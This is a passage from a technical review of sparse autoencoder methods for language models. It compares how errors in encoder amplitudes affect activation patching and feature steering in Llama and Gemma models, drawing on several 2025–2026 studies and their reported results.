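where $g$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the activation. Suppose that the model's answer depends only on the second of the two atoms. The patch (1, 0.5) then has half the intended effect on the answer. Doubling it to (2, 1) restores the effect, but now pushes the first feature twice as far as intended. Any output that depends on the first feature was right before and is now wrong.

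### Same atoms, different strengths

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, measured how much the amplitudes matter when the model, the dictionary and the group of atoms stay the same. They used pairs of sentence openings that call for different next words. In most experiments, one opening had a singular subject and called for "is", the other had a plural subject and called for "are", and another noun came between the subject and the verb as a distraction. They patched a group of 6 or 12 atoms from one opening (the donor) into the other (the recipient) and measured, in logits, how much the margin between the model's scores for the two answers changed. They counted a transfer if the donor's answer overtook the recipient's.

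The reference patch used the encoder's own codes. The main alternative used coefficients refitted by nonnegative least squares on only the atoms that the encoder had activated. Since the refit could not add atoms, the comparison is almost purely a test of amplitudes. The SAEs used JumpReLU, so the refits mainly corrected errors other than shrinkage.

Because a refit changes the length of a patch as well as its direction, Zhang and colleagues equalised the strength of the patches before comparing them, in several ways. They multiplied the refitted patch by a factor that gave it the same total length as the encoder's patch, or by a separate factor at each token. They also tried calibrating on the output. For each input, they searched for the factor at which the refitted patch changed the model's next-token distribution by as much as the encoder's patch did. Their measure of that change was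 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} ,$$

where $p$ is the distribution before the patch, $q$ the distribution after it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A variant removed the two answers from both distributions first.

The clearest test used 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, with the materials and the main analysis fixed in advance. The encoder's patch caused 175 transfers. In the table, the gap is the average absolute difference between a patch's effect on the margin and the effect of the encoder's patch.

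| Refitted patch | Gap (logits) | Transfers lost | Transfers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | 0.213 | 3 | 9 |
| Same total length | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| Same length at each token | 0.134 | 10 | 2 |
| Same output divergence | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Same output divergence, answers removed | 0.029 | 2 | 0 |

The last row comes from a follow-up that they designed after seeing the other results.

Re-estimating the amplitudes made little difference overall. On an earlier set of inputs with the same SAE, the encoder's patch had a median effect of 3.3 logits, about 15 times the difference between its effect and that of the refit that was not rescaled. That refit changed the outcome on only 12 of the 304 inputs. But a small difference can decide the answer when the margin is close to zero. In one example about a schoolgirl, the encoder's patch lowered the margin in favour of "is" from 4.92 to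 −0.23, while the refit of the same total length lowered it to 0.03, so only the encoder's patch changed the answer.

Rescaling the refit to match the total length reduced the number of transfers it caused from 181 to 165. A patch's length is evidently a poor guide to its effect, as one would expect if the patches also differ in direction or in how they spread over the tokens.

A single factor per input is not always the best correction, even when calibrated on the output. In a second task, the model had to choose between "himself" and "herself". On 24 inputs, too few for a confidence interval, matching the length at each token left a gap of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching the output divergence and 0.085 for matching the total length. The refitted patches pointed almost exactly the same way as the encoder's (average cosine about 0.998), but distributed their length differently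 over the tokens. On a larger set of 40 inputs, matching the divergence with the answers removed raised the gap from 0.089 to 0.139.

### Codes built to disagree

Refits stay fairly close to the encoder's code. To see how far the effects could differ, Zhang and colleagues also constructed codes with an optimiser that reduced the patch's overlap with the encoder's patch as far as it could. The optimiser did not use the effect on the answers. The codes had to use only the encoder's active atoms, reconstruct the activations no worse than the encoder did, and give a patch of the same length at every token.

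On 504 inputs to Gemma-2-9B, the constructed patches had a median cosine of 0.83 with the encoder's patches, a rotation of about 33°. The constructed patches could use only atoms in the encoder's support, so this rotation came entirely from changing the strengths of atoms that were already active, possibly reducing some to zero.

Output calibration succeeded on 478 of the 504 inputs, reducing their average gap from 0.752 to 0.028 logits and the number on which the two patches disagreed about a transfer from 77 to 8. On the other 26, the search found no factor between 0 and 2 that matched the output divergence. These had been the hardest cases, with an average gap of 1.98 logits before calibration. With them included, each at the best factor tried, the average gap over all 504 inputs fell from 0.816 to 0.076 logits.

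Even with a correct support and a good reconstruction, the amplitudes can therefore vary considerably, enough to change what an intervention does. Least squares still has a single solution on a fixed support, but the constructed codes only had to reconstruct as well as the encoder, whose amplitudes are not the least-squares ones. An optimiser searched for these codes, so the test is not evidence that an SAE would produce them by itself.

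### Calibration as a diagnostic

The method that produced the fall from 0.752 to 0.028 couldn't serve as a repair in practice. For each input, it requires the output that the encoder's patch produces on that input, so anyone able to use it already has the result they are trying to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues chose a single factor using other inputs and applied it to 346 inputs to Gemma-2-9B, the average gap fell only from 0.876 to 0.704 logits, and the gap grew on 216 of them. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a shared factor worked better, reducing the average gap from 0.561 to 0.313, but it still increased the gap on 24 of 64 inputs.

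The calibration target also overlaps with the score. If a patch mostly moves probability between "is" and "are", matching the total change in the distribution nearly determines the change in the margin. Removing the two answers from the target weakens this connection but doesn't eliminate it, because words such as "was" and "were" can carry the same information.

Agreement with the encoder is also not evidence that a code is true, because the encoder makes errors of its own. Where a refit disagreed with the encoder, the refit may have been more accurate. All the alternatives also inherited the encoder's support, so any atom the encoder missed was missing from every code in the comparison. The inputs were favourable as well. For the constructed codes in Gemma-2-9B, only 252 of 1,984 sentence pairs passed all the checks, which required the model to answer correctly and the reconstruction to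 barely change its output.

Calibration can't make up for the wrong atoms. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues patched six random atoms and weakened the patch on the original group until both patches changed the output distribution by about the same amount. On the 25 inputs where this matching worked, the original group moved the margin 0.73 logits towards the donor's answer, while the random group moved it 0.10. By contrast, differences in amplitude within the right group mostly disappeared after the same kind of matching. The test used only one random group, and neither patch changed any answers at this low strength.

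### Choosing which atom to steer with

Steering by addition does not use the code of the current input, so errors in that code cannot explain poor results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each. The concepts came from existing, automatically written labels of SAE atoms. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

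| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, atom with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, atom that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference-in-means steering uses the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Like SAE steering, it adds a vector along a single direction, but it gets that direction from labelled examples.

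The last two rows show that an atom active on the right inputs does not necessarily produce the right outputs. Choosing the atom that best detected the concept in labelled data raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some atoms mainly respond to patterns in the input, and others mainly make the model more likely to write certain words. One example is an atom in an early layer that is active on the word "primary". Adding a moderate amount of it had no visible effect, and adding a large amount made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Adding a suitable amount of a different atom, in a later layer, made the model write fluent sentences about hair. The first atom is a good detector of "primary", so the encoder makes no support error by activating it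 on that word, but it would be a mistake to choose that atom to make the model write "primary".

Their test for a useful atom takes one run of the model. They project the atom's direction onto the vocabulary to find the 20 words that it most promotes, then amplify the atom on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of those words now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, the atom's output score is approximately

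$$\Big(1-\frac rV\Big)p .$$

Most atoms in early layers scored close to zero, and high scores were mainly found in later layers.

On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only atoms with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues published. The unfiltered runs by Arad and colleagues already scored higher than those, perhaps partly because the test instructions differed or the judge was unstable. The filtered averages also cover only the atoms that passed, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. The filter identifies concepts that an SAE can steer but doesn't provide better atoms for the rest.

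Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found that interpretability predicts steering only weakly. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. They then selected atoms by a different output test, which measures how much amplifying an atom changes the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new test. For each SAE, they tried several subsets of the ranked atoms and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the 0.328 figure.

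A more recent result complicates the distinction between input and output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled atoms with the topic tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched an atom to a tag by the share of a post's tokens on which the atom was active, so they used the estimated support and ignored the amplitudes. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs of atom and tag. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these atoms came close to the published LoRA score for several forums but stayed below prompting. They also filtered by output score, but dropping that filter made only a modest difference.

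Atoms chosen for detection therefore steered well in Jørgensen and Hansen's study but not in AxBench. This may be because Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then had to find an atom for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched many atoms and tags and kept only the best-fitting pairs. Their tags were also simpler than the AxBench labels. Prompting also worked better with these simpler tags, so part of the gain in steering probably came from easier concepts.

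Steering with several atoms at once also requires choosing a support, but here the researcher chooses it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking atoms and found that adding more top-ranked atoms did not consistently improve steering with any of them. Beyond some number, atoms with little or negative effect begin to outweigh the useful ones.

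### Choosing the strength

Amplitudes re-enter steering through the choice of $\alpha$. In AxBench,

$$\alpha=s\,m_j ,$$

where $m_j$ is the atom's largest recorded amplitude and $s$ is an adjustable factor. If the encoder underestimates all of an atom's amplitudes by 30%, $m_j$ is 30% too low as well, and the same $s$ gives a weaker push. Tuning $s$ separately for each atom removes the problem. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for each concept on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. Unlike output calibration, this procedure gives a factor that a researcher can use on new prompts.

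Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all atoms, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for each concept, so a shared strength is unlikely to explain the low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose strengths separately, clamping each atom to a value between 100 and 575, and they kept the unreconstructed part of the activation. With a clamp at 100, an error of 5 in the encoder's estimate changes the final strength by only 5%.

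Arad and colleagues used a different unit, the largest coefficient of any atom on the current input, so the size of the push depends on how accurately the encoder estimated another atom's strength. Their formula also replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, so errors elsewhere in the code become part of the edit. Addition is independent of the code only if neither the unit nor the rest of the activation comes from the code.

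Tuning the strength can help only if some strength produces the intended effect. In AxBench, increasing the strength always made the model follow instructions less well. In later layers, it also made the concept more prominent, but in earlier layers the concept became more prominent and then less so. An edit's effect is therefore not proportional to its size, so doubling an edit that has half the intended effect may not give the full effect. Even with the "hair" atom, too high a strength made the model repeat "hair" endlessly.

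Ablation and patching have no single strength to tune, because the right amount to remove or transfer varies from input to input. The researcher takes that amount from the sparse code. They can correct a systematic error in advance, such as a known percentage of shrinkage, but if the error varies with the other active features, they have to re-estimate the amplitudes for each input. Even then, the amount will be wrong if the support omits an overlapping atom.
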